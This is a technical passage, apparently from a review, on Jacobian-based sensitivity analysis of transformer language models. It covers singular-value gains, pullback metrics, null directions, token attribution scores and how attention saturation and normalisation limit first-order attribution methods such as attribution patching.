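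Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, instead interpret the average Jacobian as the least-squares slope, the best single linear map for predicting later final states from middle-layer states across many texts. The two would be equal if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ. For f(x) = x³, both are 3 when x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If x is always either +1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this source of error and found that in Qwen3-8B it shrinks towards the end of the network, as does the error from curvature, so their interpretation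 is most plausible for the later layers.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts. The lens matrix thus describes a typical effect only in the sense of a mean, which a few large effects can dominate.

### Which map answers which question

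One example can show how the three maps differ. Let the output be c·x·sigmoid(x), where c is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, and take x = 2 in a context where c = +1.

| Map | Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Jacobian | 1.091 | How will the output respond to a small change in this text? |
| Detached Jacobian | 0.881 | How can this output be written as an exact sum of contributions from its inputs? |
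| Averaged Jacobian | 0 | What effect does the change have on average across contexts? |

Someone who attacks a particular text needs the ordinary Jacobian. For a defender, a large gain in the averaged map along some direction shows that at least one of the contexts behind it has a gain at least as large along that direction, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. But a small average gain doesn't show that any particular text is safe.

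## Which input directions matter, and which do not

How much the late hidden state y changes depends heavily on the direction in which the embedding moves. For a direction v of length 1, the first-order prediction is that y changes by a length of ‖J_t v‖, called the gain along v. Embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so there are far too many directions to test one at a time. The gains can instead be computed from a set of perpendicular input directions whose effects are also perpendicular, which every matrix has.

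### Singular vectors and gains

The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as a sum of simple pieces:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

The right singular vectors v₁, …, v_d are perpendicular input directions of length 1. The left singular vectors u₁, …, u_d are the perpendicular output directions that they produce. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the gains, so a small step of length ε along v₁ moves the output by about εσ₁ along u₁. For any other direction v of length 1,

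gain(v)² = σ₁²(v₁·v)² + σ₂²(v₂·v)² + … + σ_d²(v_d·v)²

The factors (v_i·v)² add up to 1, so the squared gain is a weighted average of the squared singular values, and the gain cannot exceed σ₁ in any direction.

The toy model's Jacobian, [6 1; 2 1], decomposes as follows:

| Input direction | Gain | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.20) | 6.45 | (0.94, 0.33) |
| (−0.20, 0.98) | 0.62 | (−0.33, 0.94) |

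Increasing a alone has a gain of 6.32, slightly less than the best mixture of a and b.

Gains in a real model vary far more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues report that the largest singular value is 615, the second is 387, the fiftieth is 31, and the last is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. This is one prompt, but Ostrow and colleagues also found spectra they could describe with power laws in four models, for Jacobians that start from a middle layer.

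Gain depends on the scale of the embeddings, so a gain of 615 isn't alarming in itself. A model with embeddings ten times longer could compute the same function with gains ten times smaller. The relative spread of gains across directions is more informative, because rescaling all the embeddings doesn't change it.

### Finding the most sensitive direction

Power iteration can find the most sensitive direction, v₁, with a few matrix-vector products and without building J_t. It starts from a random direction v, computes J_t v with a forward product and then J_tᵀJ_t v with a backward product, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component along v_i by σ_i², so the v₁ component gradually becomes the largest. After q rounds, the ratio of the v₂ component to the v₁ component has been multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)^(2q).

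In the toy model, one round starting from the insensitive direction (0, 1) gives (8, 2), or (0.97, 0.24) after rescaling, where the gain is already 6.44. For the Llama prompt, each round multiplies the second component by about 0.40 relative to the first, so five rounds, which take ten products, shrink it about a hundredfold. If the two largest gains are nearly equal, the direction converges slowly, but the estimated gain may still be accurate because every mixture of the two directions has nearly the same gain.

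A variant finds several directions at once. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, used it on image models that treat patches of a picture as tokens. They changed features inside the network and measured the effect on a later output, such as a map of estimated depths. They needed only two rounds when the gains dropped sharply after the last direction they sought, but about fifteen when the gains were similar across directions.

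They also found that the top 20 directions accounted for about 96% of the total squared gain in two depth-estimation settings. The share was only 33% when they changed layer-10 features of the model DINOv2 and read its final summary vector, which is the closest of their cases to a late hidden state. Even 33% is a lot for 20 directions out of nearly 200,000, but a short list of sensitive directions can still leave out most of a model's sensitivity.

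### Worst-case and random directions

Suppose a Jacobian with 4,096 input dimensions has one singular value of 30 and 4,095 singular values of 0.5. Its worst gain is 30. For a random direction, each factor (v_i·v)² averages 1/4,096, so the average squared gain is

(30² + 4,095 × 0.5²) / 4,096 ≈ 0.47

The root-mean-square gain is the square root of this, about 0.69. The worst direction is therefore 44 times as sensitive as a typical one.

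Repeating the test with more random directions helps little. Among a thousand of them, the largest gain would typically be about 1.7. To reach even half the worst gain, a direction must lie within about 60° of v₁ or its opposite, and in 4,096 dimensions the chance that a random direction does so is less than one in 10²⁰⁰.

The published singular values for the Llama prompt show the same effect in a weaker form. Singular values are listed in decreasing order, so the first, second and fiftieth bound the root-mean-square gain between 12 and 53. The most sensitive direction is therefore between 12 and 52 times as sensitive as a typical one. *JIVE* (2026) describes a practical consequence in image generators, where random changes to the input mostly had no meaningful effect on the final picture because much of each change lay along directions with small singular values.

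A robustness test with random noise measures the typical gain. Liew and colleagues, for example, analyse Gaussian noise on the input embeddings. To first order, the average squared change in the hidden state equals the noise variance per coordinate times the sum of all squared singular values. A single gain of 30 is hard to notice in this sum if thousands of other directions contribute. Liew and colleagues also assume an upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change. This limit must be at least σ₁, the gain in the worst direction, so it greatly overstates the effect of most noise.

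Passing a noise test is weak evidence that a model is robust to a deliberately chosen perturbation, because an adversary with the weights can find v₁ by power iteration and perturb the input along it. For accidental errors with no preferred direction, the root-mean-square gain is the better measure.

### The pullback metric and its null directions

The squared length of the predicted output change is ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ. The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which defines the length of an input step as the length of the output change it is predicted to cause. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For the toy model, G = [40 8; 8 2]. Steps of 0.1 in a and 0.1 in b have the same ordinary length, but their lengths under G are 0.63 and 0.14.

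*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) uses a weaker notion of a metric, which can give nonzero steps zero length. These steps lie along null directions, for which Jv = 0. Any function with more inputs than outputs has null directions. A 1,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096,000 input numbers, while its final hidden state has 4,096, so at least 99.9% of the prompt's independent directions are null.

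With one token, there are as many inputs as outputs, but the final normalisation still makes one input direction practically null. It fixes the length of its output before the learned rescaling, so the output can vary in one fewer dimension. The tiny last singular value in the Llama example fits this. If an analyst reads a single logit instead of the hidden state, all input directions perpendicular to that logit's gradient are null.

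A large step in a null direction can still change the output substantially. For example, f(a, b) = a² + b² has gradient (2, 0) at the point (1, 0), so the b direction is null. A step of 0.1 in b raises f by 0.01, a step of 1 raises it by 1, and a step of 10 raises it by 100. The zero derivative means that the effect shrinks faster than the step as the step approaches zero, but it doesn't limit the effect of a large step.

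The function f stays exactly constant along the circle around the origin. This path starts in the null direction and then bends, because the null direction is different at each point. Taking short steps and recomputing the null direction each time approximates the circle. A single straight step of length 1 raises f by 1, ten steps of 0.1 raise it by 0.1 in total, and a hundred steps of 0.01 raise it by only 0.01.

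Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, applied this procedure to text and image transformers. At each step, they compute the pullback metric from input embeddings to the model's output, pick a random null direction and move a short way along it. They set the step length to one divided by the largest gain, as a compromise between accuracy and speed. With the language model BERT, a thousand steps took about two hours per sentence on average.

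To interpret these walks as text, they capped the altered vectors to the range of the original embeddings, decoded them into tokens and substituted the results into the sentence. In a test on eight hateful sentences, some of the rewritten versions changed the classifier's decision, although in theory the output is constant along an exact null path. Short straight steps, capping and decoding all depart from that path. Decoding is the most serious problem for text because it replaces a continuous change along a chosen direction with a jump to another word. Still, the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant, and higher than in a comparison that followed directions with nonzero gain.

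Because of rounding, even a tiny step along a null direction can change the most likely token, but only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues chose an input for which they were almost tied and moved it over a grid of points, by at most about 10⁻⁸ in two directions at once. With the two most sensitive directions, the most likely token differed in 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. Replacing the second direction with the practically null one lowered this only to 15%.

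### Why text has no tangent directions

A tangent direction at a point is the velocity of a curve passing through it. Curves in ℝⁿ are unrestricted and can leave a point in any direction, so Benfenati and Marta treat every displacement as a tangent vector. In embedding space, every change to an embedding is therefore a tangent direction, whether or not it leads towards a word's embedding.

Image researchers often use "tangent direction" more narrowly. They assume that realistic pictures form a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, and they call the directions along that surface tangent. For example, turning a camera slightly changes thousands of pixels together and produces another realistic picture, while changing the same pixels independently produces noise.

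This restriction can greatly change the results of a sensitivity analysis. Let the columns of a matrix B be perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent directions at an input. The singular values of JB are then the gains for realistic small changes. In the invented spectrum above, if the surface were perpendicular to v₁, the largest gain along it would be 0.5, compared with 30 in the full space.

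Text does not fit this picture because the permitted inputs are a finite set of isolated points. A continuous curve that starts at the embedding of "John" and visits only vocabulary embeddings has to stay at "John", so its velocity is zero. The zero vector is therefore the only tangent vector, and the question of which realistic small change matters most has no answer.

Analysts get around this in several ways. The simplest is to allow all directions in the embedding space and limit only the length of the step, which suits an attacker who can supply vectors. Bond and colleagues do something similar for image features. They state that they assume no surface, and they claim only that their top directions are the most sensitive in the full feature space. Another option is to use the difference between two word embeddings as the step, although it may be too long for a first-order prediction.

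A third approach fits a smooth surface to data, usually inside the network, where context makes hidden states more varied than the embedding table. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to approximate the geometry of layer-28 states in Llama-3.1-8B. They do not claim that a true smooth surface exists, since their data for each task consist of a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each. Following the learned geometry reliably moved the model to the intended answer on four tasks, involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, but the model's behaviour along the way was more natural than with the alternatives only for weekdays and months.

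Using a fitted surface may also add nothing. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (Konior, Quemy and colleagues, 2026) classified sentences using pullback metrics computed from a separately trained encoder on BERT's layer-9 states. Restricting the metric to an estimated data surface gave the same or worse accuracy on every dataset. The test used hidden states and an added encoder, so it provides little evidence about BERT's own sensitivity. But the paper also cites earlier findings that token embeddings may not form a smooth surface, and together these results are a reason for caution about "on-surface" directions in text. For a language model's input embeddings, it is safer to report sensitive directions in the full space and examine real word replacements separately.

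### Measuring change in the output distribution

Changes of equal length in y can affect next-word prediction differently, but the gains above do not reflect this difference. A change that adds the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, while an equally long change in another direction might change which word is most probable.

The KL divergence takes this into account. Its leading term, given earlier, is ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W is called the Fisher matrix of the softmax. The formula follows from the definition of the divergence as the sum of p_i log(p_i/p′_i) over the vocabulary, where p is the original distribution and p′ the new one. The slope of the divergence with respect to the i-th logit is p′_i − p_i, which is zero at the unchanged input. Its second derivatives there form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and W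 on the right gives the second derivatives with respect to the hidden state. Because the slope is zero, the leading term is quadratic in δ, so halving a small step quarters the KL divergence but only halves the predicted movement of the hidden state.

The two-word example with "Mary" and "John" shows how large a change can be before the approximation becomes inaccurate. "Mary" starts with a logit lead of 3, and the Fisher matrix reduces to the slope calculated earlier, about 0.045. In this table the change in the logits is exact, so all the error comes from the softmax.

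| Change in the lead of "Mary" | Estimated KL divergence | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| −1 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| −6 | 0.81 | 2.72 |

The last change reverses the model's preference, and the estimate is less than a third of the actual divergence. If the model already assigns a word a probability near 1, the softmax saturates and almost every input direction looks null by this measure.

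Any Fisher matrix can be written as F = LLᵀ, so JᵀFJ is the pullback metric of LᵀJ. The tools for the hidden state therefore also work for the output distribution, with LᵀJ in place of J. Power iteration on LᵀJ finds the input direction that changes the distribution most. This direction may differ from v₁, because the direction that changes the hidden state most could barely affect the probabilities.

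### Scoring tokens with Jacobian Scopes

Analysts often want to know which token matters rather than which direction in its embedding. Liu and colleagues score token t by the length ‖rᵀJ_t‖, where r is a direction in the final hidden state. Their three Jacobian Scopes differ only in the choice of r.

| Score | Direction r | Aspect of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | Unembedding row of a chosen word | That word's logit |
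| Fisher Scope | Top eigenvector of F | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | y divided by its length | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope's direction keeps the length of the unembedding row, while the other two directions have length 1, but this doesn't affect how tokens are ranked. Temperature Scope relies on the logits being Wy. Lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which concentrates the distribution on the most likely words.

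Fisher Scope discards much of F. In Llama-3.2 1B, the top eigenvector accounted for about 37% of the sum of F's eigenvalues on average, and the top ten for about 65%. Yet combining up to 256 eigenvectors improved the token ranking only marginally, apparently because the tokens that move the distribution along its most sensitive direction are mostly the same ones that move it along the others.

Liu and colleagues ran the zeroing test described earlier on two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, ranging from 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 narrative passages and 1,000 German–English translations, and zeroed the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. They compared their method with two others. The first multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and the second is integrated gradients with 20 points along the path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones.

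Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope beat the best rival in 10 of 12 comparisons, all with statistical significance. On translation, the result was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients clearly won for Gemma-3 4B. The winning margins were modest, between 0.03 and 0.16, when the best methods mostly scored around −0.8 to −1.9 and random choice scored between −0.2 and −0.4.

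This comparison favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two rivals using the same passages on which they then tested the difference. However, Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both rivals in 11 of the 12 settings, so selection can't explain the whole result. Semantic Scope did worse than the better rival in all four Qwen settings, and all the methods use gradients, so the advantage seems to come less from the Jacobian itself than from tracking the whole distribution or the model's confidence.

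Zeroing an embedding is an unnatural intervention, so the test was repeated with a padding vector instead. With the padding vector, a Scope had the best or joint-best average in all 12 settings. For Gemma-3 1B, however, the methods became almost indistinguishable, with averages from −0.80 to −0.81 on the narrative passages.

Neither version of the test checks the gain that the Jacobian assigns to a direction. The score for token t comes from the most effective direction in its embedding, but zeroing moves the embedding a long way along −x_t, which is usually a different direction. The test also removes many tokens at once, so it includes interactions that the score leaves out. Testing the first-order prediction requires making a small change along a known direction and comparing the predicted change in y with the measured one.

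Benfenati and colleagues scored each token by the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric for its embedding and compared the scores with the words that annotators had marked as reasons for labelling a text hateful or offensive. The average cosine similarity was 0.707 for their method, 0.700 for an established method called Relevancy, and 0.583 for one based on attention weights. With standard deviations of about 0.3 across texts, the lead over Relevancy is negligible. Agreement with annotators also differs from faithfulness to the model, because a classifier may depend on words that no person would consider a reason.

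## How attention and normalisation bend the response

A gain stays accurate only while the Jacobian barely changes along the step. Each neuron in a feed-forward block follows its own fixed curve, such as x·sigmoid(x), whereas each output number in attention and normalisation depends on many inputs at once. The derivatives of attention and normalisation are short enough to write in full, and comparing them with the exact functions shows when the first-order prediction is too small or too large.

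### The two parts of an attention head's derivative

At each position, a head computes a query q from that position's vector. It also computes a key k_j and a value v_j from the vector at every position j that it can see. Each of the three is a fixed matrix times the vector. The score of position j is s_j = q·k_j/√m, where m is the number of entries in a key (64 in GPT-2 Small). The softmax turns the scores into weights p_j, and the head's output is o = Σ p_j v_j. By the product rule, a small change in the output has two parts:

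δo ≈ Σ p_j δv_j + Σ δp_j v_j

The first sum carries changed values at fixed weights. It is linear in the values, so it would be exact for steps of any size if the weights really stayed fixed. The second sum gives new weights to the old values, and it needs the derivative of the softmax,

δp_j ≈ p_j (δs_j − Σ p_k δs_k)

A token therefore gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Substituting this into the second sum and collecting terms gives

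Σ δp_j v_j ≈ Σ p_j δs_j (v_j − o)

Raising the score of token j moves the output towards the token's value vector v_j. The size of the move depends on the token's current attention weight and on the distance from the current output to v_j.

The score is a scaled dot product of the query and a key, so when both change, the exact score change is (δq·k_j + q·δk_j + δq·δk_j)/√m. The derivative omits the last term. When only the vector x_j at an earlier position changes, the query stays fixed and the score is linear in x_j. The score then depends only on the component of x_j along W_Kᵀq, where W_K is the matrix that produces the keys. A change of any size perpendicular to that direction leaves the head's weights at the reading position the same, though it can still change the value.

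The prediction also omits the product of the change in a token's attention weight and the change in its value. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value moves by 1. The change in value then contributes 0.6 to the new output, but the prediction includes only 0.2.

### Saturated and balanced attention

If a head attends to only two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. The first token's weight is sigmoid(s), where s is its score minus the second token's score, and the output is v₂ + sigmoid(s)(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' value vectors. The slope of the weight with respect to s is sigmoid(s)(1 − sigmoid(s)), which is 0.25 at s = 0 but only 0.0025 at s = 6.

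| Starting lead s | Starting weight | Change in s | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −6 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.231 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −6 | −1.5 | −0.498 |

At s = 6 the head attends almost entirely to the first token, and the derivative misses 97% of the effect of lowering s by 6. At s = 0 the derivative predicts that the same decrease will lower the first token's weight by three times the true amount, to −1, which is impossible because weights lie between 0 and 1. The predicted changes cancel across tokens, so the predicted weights still sum to one even when some fall outside that range.

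For a fall of 6 in the lead, the error changes sign at a starting lead between 1 and 2. The error also depends on the direction of the step. If the lead rises from 6 to 12, the weight increases by only 0.0025, a sixth of the predicted 0.015. So the first-order prediction can also overestimate the change in a saturated head, though only by a small absolute amount.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, point out that the derivative of the softmax is small both when one token takes nearly all the weight and when many tokens share it equally. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, each with a weight of 0.001. If one token's score rises by 10, the derivative predicts that its weight will rise by 0.01, but the weight actually rises to 0.96. A token that receives almost no weight from a head can therefore have a negligible gradient through that head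 and yet receive nearly all of the weight if its score rises enough.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

Leaving aside the learned rescaling, RMSNorm maps a hidden state x with d entries to √d·x/‖x‖. A small step δ changes the length ‖x‖ by x·δ/‖x‖, so the quotient rule gives

J = (√d/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The first factor makes the gain inversely proportional to the length of the hidden state. The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of the step that points along x. The learned rescaling then multiplies each row by a constant. For a whole prompt, *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) writes the Jacobian as separate blocks, one per position, because normalisation doesn't move information between tokens.

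For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the normalised vector is √2·(0.6, 0.8), or about (0.85, 1.13). Suppose x moves a distance t at right angles to itself, along (−0.8, 0.6). The Jacobian predicts that the output moves √2·t/5 in that same direction. The true output stays on a circle of radius √2, so its component along the original direction also shrinks.

| Step t | Predicted sideways change | True sideways change | True inward change | Remainder as a share of true change |
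|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.007 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 54% |
| 50 | 14.1 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 674% |

The step's length matters only relative to the length of the hidden state. For a short step perpendicular to the state, the relative error is about half the ratio of the two lengths, so a step a tenth as long as the state gives an error of about 5%. The derivative of normalisation, unlike that of the softmax, never underestimates perpendicular movement.

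A radial step that multiplies x by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, as the derivative predicts. If the step instead carries x through zero, for example from (3, 4) to (−3, −4), the output changes sign, but the derivative still predicts no change.

The projection removes only one direction out of d, and Everett found that in untrained networks it has a negligible effect on the number of directions that survive to the output. The scale factor has a larger practical effect because states differ so much in length. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that an attention head in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium lengthens the first token's state from about 500 to 3,600. After that, a step of given length at the first position has roughly a seventh of its earlier effect on the normalised state. The opposite happens at some layers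 of OLMo-2, where *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports that the first token's state has unusually small entries when it reaches a normalisation. The method caps the resulting gain to keep its gradients under control.

Implementations of normalisation add a small constant ε under the square root in the divisor. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) shows that this keeps the derivative bounded near the zero vector. With ε = 10⁻⁵, for example, normalisation can amplify a small change in its input by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, before the learned rescaling.

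*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes normalisation as counteracting amplification by attention and the feed-forward blocks. If a block lengthens the state, the next normalisation shrinks any change in the state by the same factor. But this protection depends on the direction of the change, because normalisation does not offset a block that amplifies a change perpendicular to the state without lengthening the state much.

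### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction changes

As *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out, subtracting the mean projects a vector onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero. LayerNorm then rescales the result as RMSNorm would. With C = I − 11ᵀ/d for the mean subtraction, where 1 is the vector of ones, and c = Cx for the centred state, the Jacobian is

J = (√d/‖c‖)(I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²)C

Mean subtraction is linear, so it adds no error of its own. It also creates a second null direction, because adding the same number, however large, to every entry of x does not change the output.

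LayerNorm divides by the root mean square of the centred state c, which can be far smaller than that of x. For x = (9, 10, 11), RMSNorm divides by 10.03 and LayerNorm by 0.82, so LayerNorm's gain is about twelve times as large in the directions it keeps. A step that is short relative to x may therefore be long relative to c, and the first-order error depends on the step's length relative to c.

LayerNorm in two dimensions is an extreme case. For x = (3, 4), centring gives (−0.5, 0.5) and rescaling gives (−1, 1). Every vector whose second entry is larger produces the same output, so the derivative at x is zero in all directions. Yet swapping the two entries changes the output to (1, −1). In GPT-2 Small, LayerNorm removes 2 of 768 directions, so its derivative is not zero in every direction.

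### What is proved about attention's smoothness

The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs there. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can have arbitrarily large norms.

Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score of two tokens is their product. Suppose the tokens are 0, L and −L, and the head reads at the first position. All three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the first token is

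1/3 + 2L²/3

The first term comes from the value at fixed weights, and the second is the variance of the three inputs. The derivative is 1 for L = 1, 67 for L = 10 and about 6,667 for L = 100, so no constant can bound it for every L.

Such a steep slope holds only for small changes to the input. With L = 10, raising the first token by 0.1 moves the output by 5.8, fairly close to the predicted 6.7. Raising it by 1 moves the output by 10.0, far less than the predicted 67. The output is a weighted average of the inputs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The large spread that makes the slope steep also makes the softmax saturate quickly.

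Kim and colleagues note that bounded inputs restore a finite constant, though one that depends on the bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. If none of the n input vectors is longer than R, their bound for a single head is

√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars denote a matrix's largest singular value. The bound grows like √n, and some inputs really do reach that rate unless n is extremely large. Castin and colleagues also derived similar bounds for masked attention, the kind in language models, where a position sees only itself and earlier ones.

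This result applies to real transformers because normalisation limits the length of the vectors that enter attention. The limit R depends on the normalisation's learned parameters, not on the text. But the bound is too high to be very useful. With matrices of norm 1, 1,000 tokens and vectors of length √768, as in GPT-2 Small before the learned rescaling, it is about 84,000. The bound alone would allow an input change of length 0.01 to move the head's output by about 840.

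On ordinary text, the largest gain of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 grew only like the fourth root of the text length n. Making the text sixteen times as long would double the gain and quadruple the √n bound. Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs for which the gain grew like √n, but they built these vectors directly as inputs to the attention layer, so there might not be any text or choice of input embeddings that would produce them.

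Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that depends on the attention weights themselves. For a head with weight matrix P, whose row P_i holds the weights at position i, they show that the largest gain is at most

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·max_i ‖diag(P_i) − P_iᵀP_i‖)

where X holds all the input vectors. The first term in the brackets bounds the effect of changed values, and the second the effect of changed weights. The last factor is the largest gain of the softmax, which is never above ½. It falls to almost zero in a saturated head, where the second term nearly disappears.

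The formula can grow faster with n than Castin and colleagues' bound, but it was tighter on the image transformers that Yudin and colleagues tested. Their estimate of the softmax's gain was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. They also trained image models with a penalty on this gain, which lowered the whole model's largest gain and improved its resistance to adversarial images. These results concern single heads or image models. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists constraining the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer as an open problem.

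A small gain at the current input doesn't guarantee a small gain across a larger region. In the two-token example, the slope is 0.0025 at a lead of 6, but the Lipschitz constant is 0.25 over any region that also includes a lead of 0. Even a bound that covers the whole region limits the size of the true change, not the error of the prediction. For a step of 6, a constant of 0.25 allows a change of up to 1.5. The predicted change of 0.015 and the true change of 0.498 are both within that limit, although the prediction is only about 3% of the true change.

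### Which causes more error in practice

The best direct evidence on saturation comes from Kramár and colleagues, who found that gradient estimates missed many large effects of queries and keys in Pythia-12B. When only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, so the two-token example closely matches their setting. In one experiment, they ran a prompt that paired Barcelona with Spain and substituted activations from a prompt that paired Beijing with China. The queries and keys that the estimates ranked too low were often the ones whose replacement shifted the attention weights most.

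Their repair computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the network. If M is the output score, the estimate becomes

Σ (new p_j − old p_j)·∂M/∂p_j

For the saturated head in the example, the correction replaces the predicted drop of 0.015 with the true drop of 0.498. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

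The repair is partial because attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues' second repair blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a cancellation that depends on one layer no longer hides the component. They call attribution patching with both repairs AtP*.

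This is good evidence that saturated attention hides important components, but weaker evidence about how accurate the predicted sizes are. Kramár and colleagues evaluated only rankings, because they planned to check the top candidates by activation patching. Queries and keys are also the least favourable place to test a gradient, because they affect the output only through the softmax.

A change to a whole hidden state can also affect later states without changing the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that freezing those weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of replacing a whole state, so only about a tenth depended on changes in the weights. That tenth could still cause much of the first-order error, since the rest includes everything that passes linearly through values and the residual stream.

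Normalisation is another likely source of error when whole states are exchanged. Two states from different prompts tend to have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions. If (−4, 3) replaces (3, 4), both of length 5, RMSNorm's output changes by (−1.98, −0.28). The derivative predicts (−1.13, 0.85), because it includes the new direction being added but not the old one being removed. Freezing the divisor gives the exact answer here because the lengths are equal, but it is the wrong choice for small steps. Nanda had recommended freezing it when patching large components, and Kramár and colleagues thought this would probably help with residual-stream states but did not test it.

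Baroni and colleagues tested normalisation's role by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of the GPT-2 models with a fixed average, which makes the layer linear. Replacing them all at once ruined the models, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, with a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher on a filtered collection of texts.

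They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts of the John and Mary kind, replacing the residual stream before each layer. The control was a copy that had received the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates clearly more accurate, as it should have if LayerNorm were the main obstacle. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, where a positive number would have meant smaller errors.

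Comparing the same models shows that normalisation can still badly distort a single step. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head's output adds to a logit without passing through later layers, and it holds the divisor of the final normalisation fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. Removing one head's output changes the divisor only a little, but the new divisor rescales the contributions of all the other components. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero because the last step is linear. The two findings are compatible because attribution patching also differentiates the divisor, so it already includes the divisor's response to a small step.

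On this evidence, normalisation is probably not the main source of error in attribution patching, and researchers would gain little by linearising it alone. Zhang and Wang similarly count LayerNorm among the nearly linear parts of a network in normal use. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors must come from other nonlinearities, but their experiment does not show whether attention or the feed-forward blocks matter more. The experiment is also limited because the extra training changed the models in other ways, which is hard to avoid. For example, it made GPT-2 Medium overconfident and removed the unusual length of its first token's state. The remaining parts may now supply some of the curvature that normalisation used to provide.

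The case that saturated attention causes first-order errors is stronger for changes to queries and keys than for changes to whole hidden states. Even for queries and keys, correcting the first softmax after the change leaves the errors from the network downstream, which Zhang and Wang found to be the larger part of the total error.

### From internal activations to input embeddings

The formulas above also apply to input embeddings, but the error rates measured on internal activations do not carry over. A change to an embedding can alter queries, keys and values in every layer, so it passes through many more softmaxes than a change to a key near the end of the network.

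Baroni and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because it includes changes to the input embedding itself. Those changes swap one name for another, which is a large step, and they averaged the improvement over all layers. The result gives no reason to expect that removing normalisation would make predictions from the embedding more accurate, but it doesn't measure the error for a small continuous change. They also measured the difference between two logits, which cancels errors that affect both equally, though those errors would still count as part of the remainder in the hidden state.

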